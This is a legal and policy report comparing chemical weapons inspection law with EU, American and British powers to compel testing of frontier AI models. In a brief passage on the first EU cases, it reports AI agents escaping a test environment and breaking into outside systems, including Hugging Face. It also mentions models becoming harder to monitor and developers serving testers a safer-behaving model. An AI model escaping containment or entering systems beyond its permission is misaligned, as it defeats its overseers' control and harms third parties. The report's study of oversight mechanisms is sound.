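The government needs an administrative warrant for a routine inspection. Its affidavit must show that the convention is in force, that the plant is subject to routine inspection, and that the OPCW followed its own procedures in choosing the plant. The affidavit must also state what the inspectors will examine and when. The government does not have to show that the company has done anything wrong. If the affidavit meets these requirements, the judge must issue the warrant promptly.

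The affidavit must also show that the inspection stays within annual limits. In a calendar year, a plant like the one in Ohio can receive at most two routine inspections, and the country can receive at most 20 at plants in the Ohio plant's category and Schedule 3 plants combined. The convention's annex sets the same national limit.

A challenge inspection without the owner's consent requires a criminal search warrant. The government has to show probable cause that someone has violated the statute and give the judge the requesting state's evidence or reasons. This could be difficult when the suspicion rests on secret intelligence. In the hypothetical, B may know about a hidden model from an intercepted message that it is unwilling to show to a judge in A.

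Anyone who wilfully refuses entry, or delays or disrupts an authorised inspection, breaks the law. Withholding consent does not appear to be an offence, because the statute expressly permits it, so the legal risk begins once the government has a warrant. The 1998 statute set a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, and up to a year in prison for knowing violations. A company that refused for a year could owe about $9 million, which might persuade a small chemical manufacturer to admit inspectors, but a frontier developer could easily afford it.

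The statute also lets the President deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States after determining that the inspection may threaten national security. The President can object to individual inspectors, including on the ground that they would endanger the country's "economic well-being", and no court can review the objection. No sample that inspectors collect in the United States may go to a laboratory abroad.

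### The British approach

In Britain, the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* lets a minister authorise an inspection without a judge's approval or the owner's consent. The authorisation names the inspectors, describes the area they may enter, and gives them the rights of access set out in the convention's verification annex. Police officers may use reasonable force to help them, and the occupier can ask to see a copy of the authorisation.

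The owner cannot go to court to stop or delay the inspection, and can challenge the authorisation only after the inspection has ended. With a similar rule, A's national authority would not have to wait for a lawsuit to end before a test. Under the Act, obstruction is punishable by a fine but not imprisonment, and the fine has no fixed maximum if the case goes to a higher court. The inspectors have much of the legal immunity that diplomats have.

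A common-law country can give ministers less power than this. Ireland's *Chemical Weapons Act, 1997* (Irish Statute Book, 1997) allows officials to enter by force only with a warrant.

The inspection sections of the British Act contain no equivalent of the American President's power to deny an inspection. However, they provide that the minister "may" issue an authorisation, so a government could block an inspection by not issuing one. Britain would still be answerable to the other parties, but the inspectors would have no authorisation to enter under the Act.

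### What the American conditions did to the treaty

The convention does not allow reservations to its articles (Article XXII). The American limits, often called reservations, are conditions the Senate attached to its consent in 1997 and provisions Congress wrote into the 1998 statute.

The warrant requirement fits the convention fairly well. The rules for challenge inspections require a state to allow the greatest degree of access it can, taking into account any constitutional obligations on searches and seizures. If a judge refuses a warrant, the United States must look for another way to answer the inspectors' question, but it has not necessarily violated the convention.

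The President's power to deny an inspection is harder to reconcile with the convention, which lets a state limit what inspectors see for security reasons but gives it no right to refuse a challenge inspection. A denial would be lawful in the United States but would probably breach the convention. The ban on exporting samples is less drastic, because laboratories in the United States can still analyse them. But the OPCW relies on a network of laboratories for independent analysis, and other governments might not trust a result from a laboratory in the country under suspicion.

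Critics argued that the American limits invited other countries to copy them. If every party could deny an inspection whenever it judged its security at risk, a challenge inspection would need the consent of the state under investigation. The United States would also find it awkward to object when another government used the same excuse. Defenders replied that the Senate would not have approved the convention without concessions, and that inspections with American limits were better than no American participation.

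The vote gives the defenders' reply some support, since the Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 and it would have failed if eight supporters had changed sides. The Senate's conditions covered the warrants and the ban on exporting samples, but Congress added the President's power to deny inspections in the statute, about eighteen months after ratification. That power therefore cannot have been a condition of the Senate's consent, though its defenders can still argue that Congress might not have passed the statute without it.

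For AI, the order of events matters as much as the content of the limits. A's negotiators could agree to a strong access clause, and A's legislature could then demand a veto before giving the national authority any powers. B would be safer if the treaty took effect only after both states had passed implementing laws and B had read A's law.

### Legal steps that would carry over to AI

An AI evaluation regime could copy much of the convention's legal structure, including compulsory declarations and an offence of obstructing an evaluation. It could also follow the American warrant rules, under which a private company can refuse consent but cannot block the inspection by doing so.

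The chemical weapons inspection rules depend on a neutral method of choosing sites because the government does not have to show suspicion. A lottery would make little sense with only a handful of frontier AI developers, but a statute could serve the same purpose by requiring testing of every model above a stated threshold.

The rules on escorts would also be useful, because a developer might be more willing to admit an evaluator if officials enforcing copyright, privacy or competition law could not accompany it. A state could keep the right to object to individual staff, although an unlimited right would let it exclude everyone from a rival state. The rule for challenge inspections, which bars nationals of both the accusing and accused states from the team, is easier for rivals to accept because it applies to them equally.

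The British ban on early court challenges would carry over only in part to AI evaluations. A chemical inspection takes a few days, and a company that later wins in court has usually lost little. A model evaluation could take weeks, but the ban might still be reasonable for remote querying or on-site testing. It would be much harder to justify if the evaluator took a copy of the weights, because a court could not undo the transfer. Courts would therefore need to hear challenges to copying the weights before the test, under a short deadline.

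### Where a model differs from a plant

The convention can list chemicals because a chemist can identify a substance from its structure. States first changed the schedules in 2019, when they added nerve agents of the type used in the Salisbury poisoning. A list of dangerous models would need constant revision, and nobody can tell exactly what a model can do from its size. The rule that covers the Ohio plant is a better precedent than the schedules. It applies because the plant makes organic chemicals in large enough quantities, whether or not they are dangerous, and a threshold based on training compute works in much the same way.

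A chemical plant also has a fixed location. The British authorisation describes an area and the American warrant describes premises, but a developer may keep copies of the same weights in several data centres, some of them abroad. A testing statute should put the duty on the developer wherever the copies are, and require it to disclose their locations, since A's national authority may need another government's help to reach some of them.

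The timetable for challenge inspections would give a dishonest AI developer far too much time to hide a dangerous model. A chemical company that tries to clean out a reactor in 108 hours may leave residue in the pipes, and guards can record the trucks that leave the site. An AI developer could replace a model with a safer version in minutes without anything leaving the site.

A declaration could include a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if the weights change. The evaluator could then check that it had received the declared model. Ordinary updates would also change the fingerprint, so the statute would have to specify which updates required a new declaration and test. Annual declarations, which suit chemical plants, would miss most of these changes.

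Fingerprints would not reveal a model that the developer never declared. The OPCW had a similar problem in Syria, where it was never able to confirm that the former government's chemical weapons declaration was complete, and more than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme. An evaluator that tested only declared models could miss others in the same way, so A would need to search for them, for example by checking records of large computing purchases.

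Managed access is the hardest part of chemical weapons inspections to apply to AI. An inspector looking for a nerve agent doesn't need to know the plant's operating temperatures or its customers' names, so the company can cover them. It can also reasonably log off its computers. An AI evaluator has to test the model itself, which is the developer's most valuable secret, so logging off the computers would make the evaluation impossible.

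Some separation is still possible with remote querying, or with approved software that reports only whether the model passed a test, much as a chemical test can report only whether a listed substance is present. The convention's requirement to offer another way of answering the question would be valuable here, because a developer that refused to hand over its weights would have to propose an alternative, such as on-site testing.

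A copy of the weights differs from a chemical sample because it would let a competitor run the model, while a few millilitres from a pipe would not let a competitor run the factory. Congress barred chemical samples from leaving the country, so it would probably be at least as strict with weights. An evaluator based in N should therefore expect to do its most intrusive testing on computers in A, and the treaty could guarantee it a secure facility there.

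A power to deny inspections on national security grounds would affect AI much more than chemical plants. Presidents would seldom have reason to protect an acetone plant, but they could argue that nearly any frontier model matters to national security. If A kept such a power, B should at least seek a time limit on any denial and a requirement that A offer another form of submission.

Chemical inspectors mostly check whether a plant is doing what the government declared, whereas an AI evaluator may be trying to discover abilities that the developer does not know about. A treaty could make AI evaluation more like chemical inspection by requiring developers to declare the results of their own safety tests and letting the evaluator repeat some of them. Repeating declared tests would be easier to describe in a warrant than a general search for dangerous abilities, but the evaluator could miss dangers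 that the developer had not tested for.

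## The European Commission's power to demand access to models

The European Union's AI Act contains the clearest power now in force to compel access to AI models. It lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, order a developer to provide access to a model for testing and fine the developer if it refuses. Because the Act is an EU regulation, it binds companies directly in all 27 member states without needing national statutes, which chemical weapons inspectors depend on.

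The Commission is the closest thing to an international evaluator with compulsory power, because 27 states share it. But it tests models to enforce EU law, and most frontier developers are based outside the EU. Its authority over them comes from the European market. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the rules cover any company that places a general-purpose model on that market, wherever the company is based. The Act calls such a company a provider, whether it charges for the model or gives it away.

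Every provider must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers must also keep technical documentation, unless their model is free and open-source and does not have "systemic risk". Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) dates these duties from 2 August 2025 and the Commission's power to fine providers from 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk when its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

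### From a question to a fine

The Commission usually begins enforcement by using Article 91 to require a provider to supply its documentation and other information about its compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted and a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. It must also warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

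Article 92 lets the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, test a model itself. The Office must first consult the AI Board, a committee of member states' representatives. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can then test a model only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is not enough to tell whether the provider is complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk to the EU. The second ground is meant mainly for risks flagged by the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Office, but it does not require an alert from them.

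The Office has to request documents before testing a model only when it is checking compliance. If a model has systemic risk, the Office can test it right away, even without suspecting the company of breaking any rule.

The Commission's request for access must state the legal basis, the purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for failing to comply. The people legally authorised to represent the company must provide the access. Before making the request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing and safeguards.

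The Commission does not need a judge's approval to request access to a model. A developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul the request, but under the EU treaties a lawsuit does not suspend a Commission decision unless the court orders it. This makes it harder for a developer to delay access by suing than it would be if the Commission needed a warrant.

Article 93 covers what the Commission can demand of the company. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, it can tell a provider to meet its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. An order to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article attaches no such condition to a withdrawal, which has only to be necessary and appropriate. The AI Office may hold another dialogue at this stage, and if the provider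 offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, far more than the American penalty for defying chemical inspectors. The Commission can impose a fine if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act, failed to comply with an information request or answered it inaccurately, ignored a measure under Article 93, or failed to give access to a model. Article 101(1) sets no daily penalty, so a developer that paid and still refused access would presumably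 face a second case.

The Commission also has no power under Article 92 to send officials into a developer's offices. Mondaq describes a power to inspect premises under Article 75a, but that power applies to AI systems, the products that companies build on models. The AI Office might inspect a European office to examine a chatbot, but it would need the developer to comply in order to examine the underlying model.

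### What the Commission can ask to see

Article 92 mentions interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) provides the details. The Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026, and it took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

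The forms of access listed in the regulation include application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which customers' software already queries a model. They also include source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The list is open-ended, and access may extend to every level that the provider gives its own employees. The access must suit the aims of the evaluation, and each decision has to specify the technical means, conditions and time limit. The Commission can also set a minimum speed and capacity, so a provider could not comply by offering a connection too slow for serious testing.

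The Commission's powers easily cover remote querying and probably cover on-site testing. It is less clear whether the Commission can demand a version of the model without its safeguards, because a company could argue that this is a different model. But providers must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation, and a model's refusal to answer any dangerous question arguably does.

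The regulation also does not specify whether "access to model weights" means a copy on the Commission's computers. A developer could offer to let testers work with the weights on its own machines and argue that this would serve the evaluation equally well.

The Commission may require the provider to switch off any logging that would record its testers' activity, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. This keeps the provider from reading the test questions and makes it harder for the provider to recognise the testers and give them a model that behaves more safely. But the regulation contains no method for checking that the model under test is the one on sale.

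Independent experts can run the evaluation on the Commission's behalf. The Commission can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, by public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. To judge their independence, it considers any ownership, management, staff or resources they share with providers, earlier appointments, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols.

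A provider's procedural rights mostly concern fines. Before imposing one, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can see the documents the findings cite, with other parties' secrets removed, and a few named outside lawyers and experts can usually read the whole file unredacted. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time a court case takes. The regulation gives the provider no comparable right to comment before the Commission demands access, although the provider can ask for more time.

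### How the text changed after consultation

The Commission consulted on a draft of the implementing regulation from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). CCIA Europe (2026), the European arm of a trade association for computer and internet companies, objected to much of the draft in its response.

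| Subject | Draft | CCIA Europe's request | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least four weeks, up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days |
| Length of the answer | 50 pages | A waiver for complex cases | 50 pages, not counting annexes |
| Depth of access | Up to weights and employee-level access | APIs first, deeper access as a last resort | Up to weights and employee-level access, if it suits the evaluation |
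| Logging | Provider may have to disable and remove it | Delete the power | Provider may have to disable it, so far as necessary |
| Choice of expert | No formal way to object | A right to object on objective grounds | Provider may submit "reasoned observations" |
| Emergency orders before a case opens | Allowed | Delete, or add a right to be heard | Allowed, with no right to be heard |

Companies gained most from the changes to the rules on experts. The Commission can now end an appointment if a provider's observations "manifestly and unequivocally" show that the expert fails the criteria, which is a high bar. CCIA Europe had complained that the draft ignored the Act's rules on protecting sensitive data, and the adopted text applies them to the experts. The association also objected to the Commission picking experts directly from the scientific panel. It saw a conflict of interest because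 the panel also raises the alerts that can lead to an evaluation, but the adopted text still allows the practice.

The Commission kept its power to switch off logging despite a reasonable security objection. The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to protect them, and a developer that keeps no record of a privileged session would struggle to notice a thief using the same access. CCIA Europe suggested controlled testing environments that keep logs while protecting the evaluators' confidentiality. The adopted wording allows this, because the Commission can switch off logging only where necessary.

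CCIA Europe's best legal argument concerned emergency orders, which can include keeping a model off the market. An implementing regulation cannot create powers that the parent law lacks. The Act authorised the Commission to write detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines, and it is doubtful that this authority covers emergency orders. If a court struck down the provision on emergency orders, the Commission could still demand access to models, because that power comes from Article 92 of the Act.

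### Where the power stops

A developer has no obligations to the Commission for a model it never places on the EU market. Selling an older model there does not by itself let the Commission demand access to a newer one. A developer could therefore avoid an evaluation by launching everywhere except the EU, but it would lose European customers for that model.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces, also excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) of the Act separately exempts research, testing and development before release. In the hypothetical, the developer in A has finished its model but not released it, so the Commission would probably have no right to test it, even if the developer planned to sell it in Europe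 the following month.

The Commission's power to demand access to models does not seem to cover those still under development. Article 92 provides for access to a "general-purpose AI model", and the definition of that term excludes them. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, described the Commission as able to evaluate models before release, and some provisions give that reading some support. Article 52 requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, which can happen well before launch, and emergency orders under the implementing regulation can stop a launch. But notification gives the Commission no access to the model, and an emergency order requires an apparent infringement.

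The Commission has a better argument when the unreleased model is an update. Its 2025 guidelines treat all development after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the Commission could claim that a new version belongs to a model already on sale. Internal use is another grey area. Recital 97 of the Act exempts a model used purely internally only if it is not essential to a product for others and does not affect the rights of people in the EU. A developer whose unreleased model writes much of the code for its commercial products might not qualify for this exemption.

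The Commission's position is also weaker against developers outside the EU. Most of them must appoint a representative in the EU before selling there, and Article 92 requires the provider or its representative to answer the Commission. The representative may be a small law firm that has never held the model's weights. National authorities can collect a fine from property in the EU, but courts elsewhere seldom enforce another government's penalties. If a developer has no assets in the EU, the Commission's main option is to order the model off the market there. That would matter little to a developer with few EU customers, and it would not work well for an open-weight model, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep using them.

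### The first requests and the dispute over testing

The first cases arose just before the Commission's powers began. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. EU officials said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before going public and that the Commission would consider a more formal follow-up, according to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*.

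The AI Office sent formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's date may be more reliable because his law firm represents providers. One set of requests asked about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

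The Commission headed the August letters "Simple request for information", which could mislead the companies. Mondaq explains that under the Act's rules for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request but can be fined for an incorrect or misleading answer. Article 101 has no such exception for models, so a provider that ignored the letter would risk a fine. Every company replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

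In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the attacks. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Constantin relied on Euronews and had not independently confirmed its report.

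The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which of them affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

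Lawyers quoted in the October coverage argued that the Act's research exemption covers incidents during testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

The official's reading is hard to reconcile with the text. A company places a model on the market by supplying it, and an agent that breaks into a website has not been supplied to anyone. Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as deliberate testing outside a laboratory to gather data on an AI system. An accidental escape is neither deliberate nor meant to gather data.

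The Commission may be able to get answers without winning this argument. If the agents ran on a model that the company already sold in Europe, the exclusion for unreleased models would not apply. The Commission can also treat the incidents as evidence of how well a company controls the models it does sell. Its position would be weakest if it demanded access to a model that had existed only inside the laboratory, and a court may have to settle the point.

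As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have begun an evaluation under Article 92. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that information requests always come first and that the Commission could open investigations. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to support every enforcement step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The signatories also wanted the EU to be able to check companies' claims, because the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

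### Using these powers for an international evaluator

The Commission could probably appoint an international evaluator's staff as its experts. Article 92 requires experts to be competent and independent of AI providers, and neither that article nor the implementing regulation restricts their nationality. The implementing regulation seems to allow the Commission to appoint a whole organisation, since it refers to an expert's ownership, governance and personnel. In the hypothetical, the evaluator in N could apply through an open call, and the developer in A could not object merely because some of the staff came from B. A's export controls might still prevent those staff from seeing the model.

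The evaluator's experience could count against it. The Commission would have to weigh any contracts under which the evaluator had tested models for developers in the past year, as well as any earlier appointment by the Commission. Neither automatically disqualifies an expert, but the bodies with the most practice at testing frontier models are the most likely to have worked for developers.

If appointed, the evaluator's staff could use their access only to test models on the Commission's behalf, on one of the two grounds in Article 92. Secrecy duties would stop them from sharing confidential results with their own organisation or the states that fund it. The Commission could not open an evaluation just because a treaty body asked for one, although the body's concerns might help it identify a systemic risk to the EU.

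The Commission has little room to pass on the findings itself. Once it has opened proceedings that may lead to a fine, the regulation forbids it to disclose business secrets or other confidential information it obtained for them. It can set aside a company's claim of confidentiality if there is an overriding interest in disclosure, after giving the company a week to object. A bare statement that a model had passed or failed might contain no secrets. Article 78 of the Act permits exchanges of confidential information with the regulators of non-EU countries that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements, but it does not mention international bodies.

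The EU could remove these obstacles by joining a testing treaty. Agreements that the EU concludes bind its institutions and member states and prevail over ordinary EU legislation, so a treaty could oblige the Commission to share its results with the evaluator in N. Legislators would probably still have to add a ground to Article 92 for testing at the evaluator's request. They would also have to narrow the research exclusion to reach the model in the hypothetical.

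## Powers to order model testing in the United States, the United Kingdom and China

Any treaty on model testing would depend heavily on American and Chinese law, because most frontier developers are in those two countries. Britain has fewer developers but runs a large government testing institute that has examined many American models. None of the three countries has a power quite like Article 92 of the EU's AI Act. The United States and Britain test the models that developers agree to submit. China requires developers to submit models before offering them to the public, but it mainly checks them for banned content.

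In each country, an international evaluator would need to know whether the government can order a developer to submit a model to government testers, whether the government could share that access with the evaluator, and what laws it would have to enact first.

### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), it was his administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. The National Security Agency (NSA) runs classified benchmarks of hacking ability, which determine whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Under the order, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), developers may ask whether a model still in development qualifies, and they may give the government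 access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners".

Some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve medicines before companies can sell them. But a May draft of the order already ruled out compulsory approval, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The draft allowed up to 90 days of government access, which the final order cut to 30.

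Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* quotes a clause of the order stating that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The clause's legal effect is fairly narrow because it stops officials from citing that section as authority for a licence but does not limit Congress or remove officials' powers under other statutes. Even without the clause, the order could not have made submission compulsory, because a president needs constitutional or statutory authority to impose a duty on a private company.

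Some critics thought the framework would be compulsory in practice. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, called it a "de facto mandatory" licensing requirement and cited Jessica Tillipman's point that companies would have to take part if they wanted federal business. Events that month gave developers another reason to volunteer. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the administration asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners and imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off two models.

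An international evaluator could not rely on this kind of pressure, because no court would enforce it and the government could stop applying it whenever its priorities changed. Outsiders also know little about how the framework operates. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst whom thezvi quotes, objected that most laboratory staff lack security clearances, so researchers might not know whether the model they were training was covered. An evaluator with foreign staff would be even less likely to find out. Neil Chilson, another analyst, noted that the order sets no firm deadline for the government to decide whether a model is covered.

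The order also does not help the government share its access. Developers provide models subject to protections for confidentiality, intellectual property and use, so an agency that passed a model to the evaluator in N without the developer's permission would violate those protections.

*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a July Bloomberg report that White House officials were also considering a more formal body, a regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. It can compel them to hand over records because federal law requires most brokers to join it. An AI version could test its members' models with their consent, but it would need a similar statute to reach a developer that refused to join.

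### CAISI's access to models

The Commerce Department's testing office, CAISI, already does much of what an international evaluator would want to do. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its earlier partnerships. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. Its agreements cover testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part.

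However, CAISI obtained all of this access by agreement, because its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, develops measurements and standards and cannot give developers orders. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that nobody in the federal government or at the developers is legally required to listen to CAISI. It seems to have tested one of Anthropic's restricted models days before the model went offline, but its findings apparently had little influence on the decision to take the model offline.

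An office without a statutory mandate is also easy to sideline. According to Transformer, the White House removed CAISI's new director four days into his tenure in April, and in June the administration stopped the office from publishing its assessment reports. The office has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Another state that relied on CAISI's reports could suddenly lose access to them.

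CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing. This is the closest the United States has come to testing models jointly with another government, but it gives the British institute no right to access a model that its developer wants to withhold.

### How far the Defense Production Act could reach

A US president who wanted to compel testing without new legislation would probably rely on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President direct private industry for national defence. Section 705 lets the President gather information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including through reports, sworn testimony, and inspection of a company's "books, records, and other writings, premises or property".

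President Biden used section 705 of the Defense Production Act in October 2023 to make developers report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected the weights and what their own safety tests had found. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 before the department finalised it. The programme required developers to report their own results, but not to let the government test their models.

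The best argument for going further rests on the word "property". A developer owns its weights and the servers that hold them, and an official could argue that inspecting a model means running it. A court might accept this for on-site testing, in which the developer's staff run the model while officials watch. But the rest of the section is about finding information that already exists. When a person defies a subpoena, for example, the section lets a court order them to testify or produce documents. Running thousands of new queries would be harder to describe as an inspection, and a demand for a version without safeguards would require the developer to build something.

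The purpose of the testing would also matter, because officials can use section 705 to administer the Act or to study whether American industry can support national defence. A study of how well frontier models could serve the armed forces would fit. Testing whether a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen would fit less well, although officials could argue that the country's defences depend on knowing the answer. Testing for an international evaluator would be harder still to justify, unless the President could show that it served American defence.

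Section 705 of the Defense Production Act probably gives the US government access to test results, technical documents and staff, and perhaps to a demonstration of the model. It is a weak basis for querying the model remotely without the developer's cooperation, and a very weak one for taking a copy of the weights. The maximum penalty for wilful refusal is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, and only the prison term might worry a frontier developer's executives.

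If a company asks for confidential treatment, the Act bars officials from disclosing its information unless the President determines that withholding it would harm national defence. The President could make that finding to share one model's information with an international evaluator, then decline to make it for the next model. Congress also has to renew section 705 periodically, so a testing programme based on it could lapse.

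Another part of the Act lets the President require companies to accept government contracts and prioritize them. A contract for ordinary access to a model might qualify. But the Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, and a developer could argue that it does not supply a model without safeguards.

### The FRONTIER Act

Several bills would replace these uncertain powers with an express duty. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, which six House members from both parties introduced on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Under the bill, the government would license and supervise private organisations that assess developers (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

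The heaviest duties would fall on developers that, over the previous three years, had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Each would have to hire a licensed assessor and give it timely access to unredacted materials, records, staff and systems. The assessor would report at least every six months. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to check earlier findings or after a serious incident.

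A developer that refused access could owe up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, far more than the section 705 fine. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order the developer to comply. A developer with billions in revenue may care more about that order than the penalty, because defying it would be contempt of court.

The bill would also cover models that a developer uses only internally. In the hypothetical, this would put A's national authority in a much better position than the European Commission, whose powers probably do not cover models before release.

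The assessors would judge whether the developer's safety framework, governance and safeguards were adequate, but would not necessarily run their own tests. They could ask to use the model if that was "reasonably necessary" for the assessment, and the developer could dispute whether a particular test met that standard. The developer could impose security rules only if they were narrowly tailored to protect its secrets, and the assessors' report would have to describe any material limits on access. The Under Secretary could obtain the full report and its supporting materials, but not the model.

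The emergency provisions give the Commerce Secretary more control over a model but no added right to test it. The Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. An order could restrict a model until the developer added specified safeguards. A developer might agree to testing in response to an order, but only after the government had found such a risk.

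An international evaluator could assess models under the bill's licensing provisions, because they do not require assessors to be American. Assessors must be independent of the AI industry and have an adequate plan, and they may subcontract part of an assessment to specialists. The evaluator in N could therefore apply for a licence or work under an American assessor, unless the Commerce Department ruled this out in the detailed rules. The developer would choose which assessor to hire, and would have little reason to pick one that employed nationals of B. B would see only the published report, from which the bill allows developers to remove trade secrets and security information.

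The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have up to a year after the first suitable assessor received its licence to begin assessments. If the department used all the time allowed, assessments might not begin until about 18 months after the bill became law.

### Bills that would have the government test models

The American AI Security Act would send models to the NSA instead of private assessors. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced it on 18 September 2026 and introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write rules with the Defense Department, the NSA and others. Developers would have to submit new and substantially modified models, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would test whether the models could help with cyberattacks or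 with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

In most cases the developer would have to implement the NSA's recommendations before release. It could release the model anyway if the government missed its deadline, so the NSA could not block a model by doing nothing. The duty to submit a model would begin only when the developer planned to release it, so a company that kept a powerful model for its own use might never have to submit it.

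The NSA would be an awkward partner for an international evaluator because it is an intelligence agency, and its test questions could reveal what the United States knows about other countries' weapons. Gottheimer argued that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. That objection would be at least as strong against an international body whose staff included nationals of a rival state.

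In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would give the testing role to the Energy Department, the agency that runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department could also request model weights, source code and training data, and the bill's language on weights is the clearest of these bills. A developer that released a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day.

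Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in September that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to test companies' products. Negotiators were also considering whether the government should have to go to a federal court to block a release. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced in July, would create a framework for testing models before deployment.

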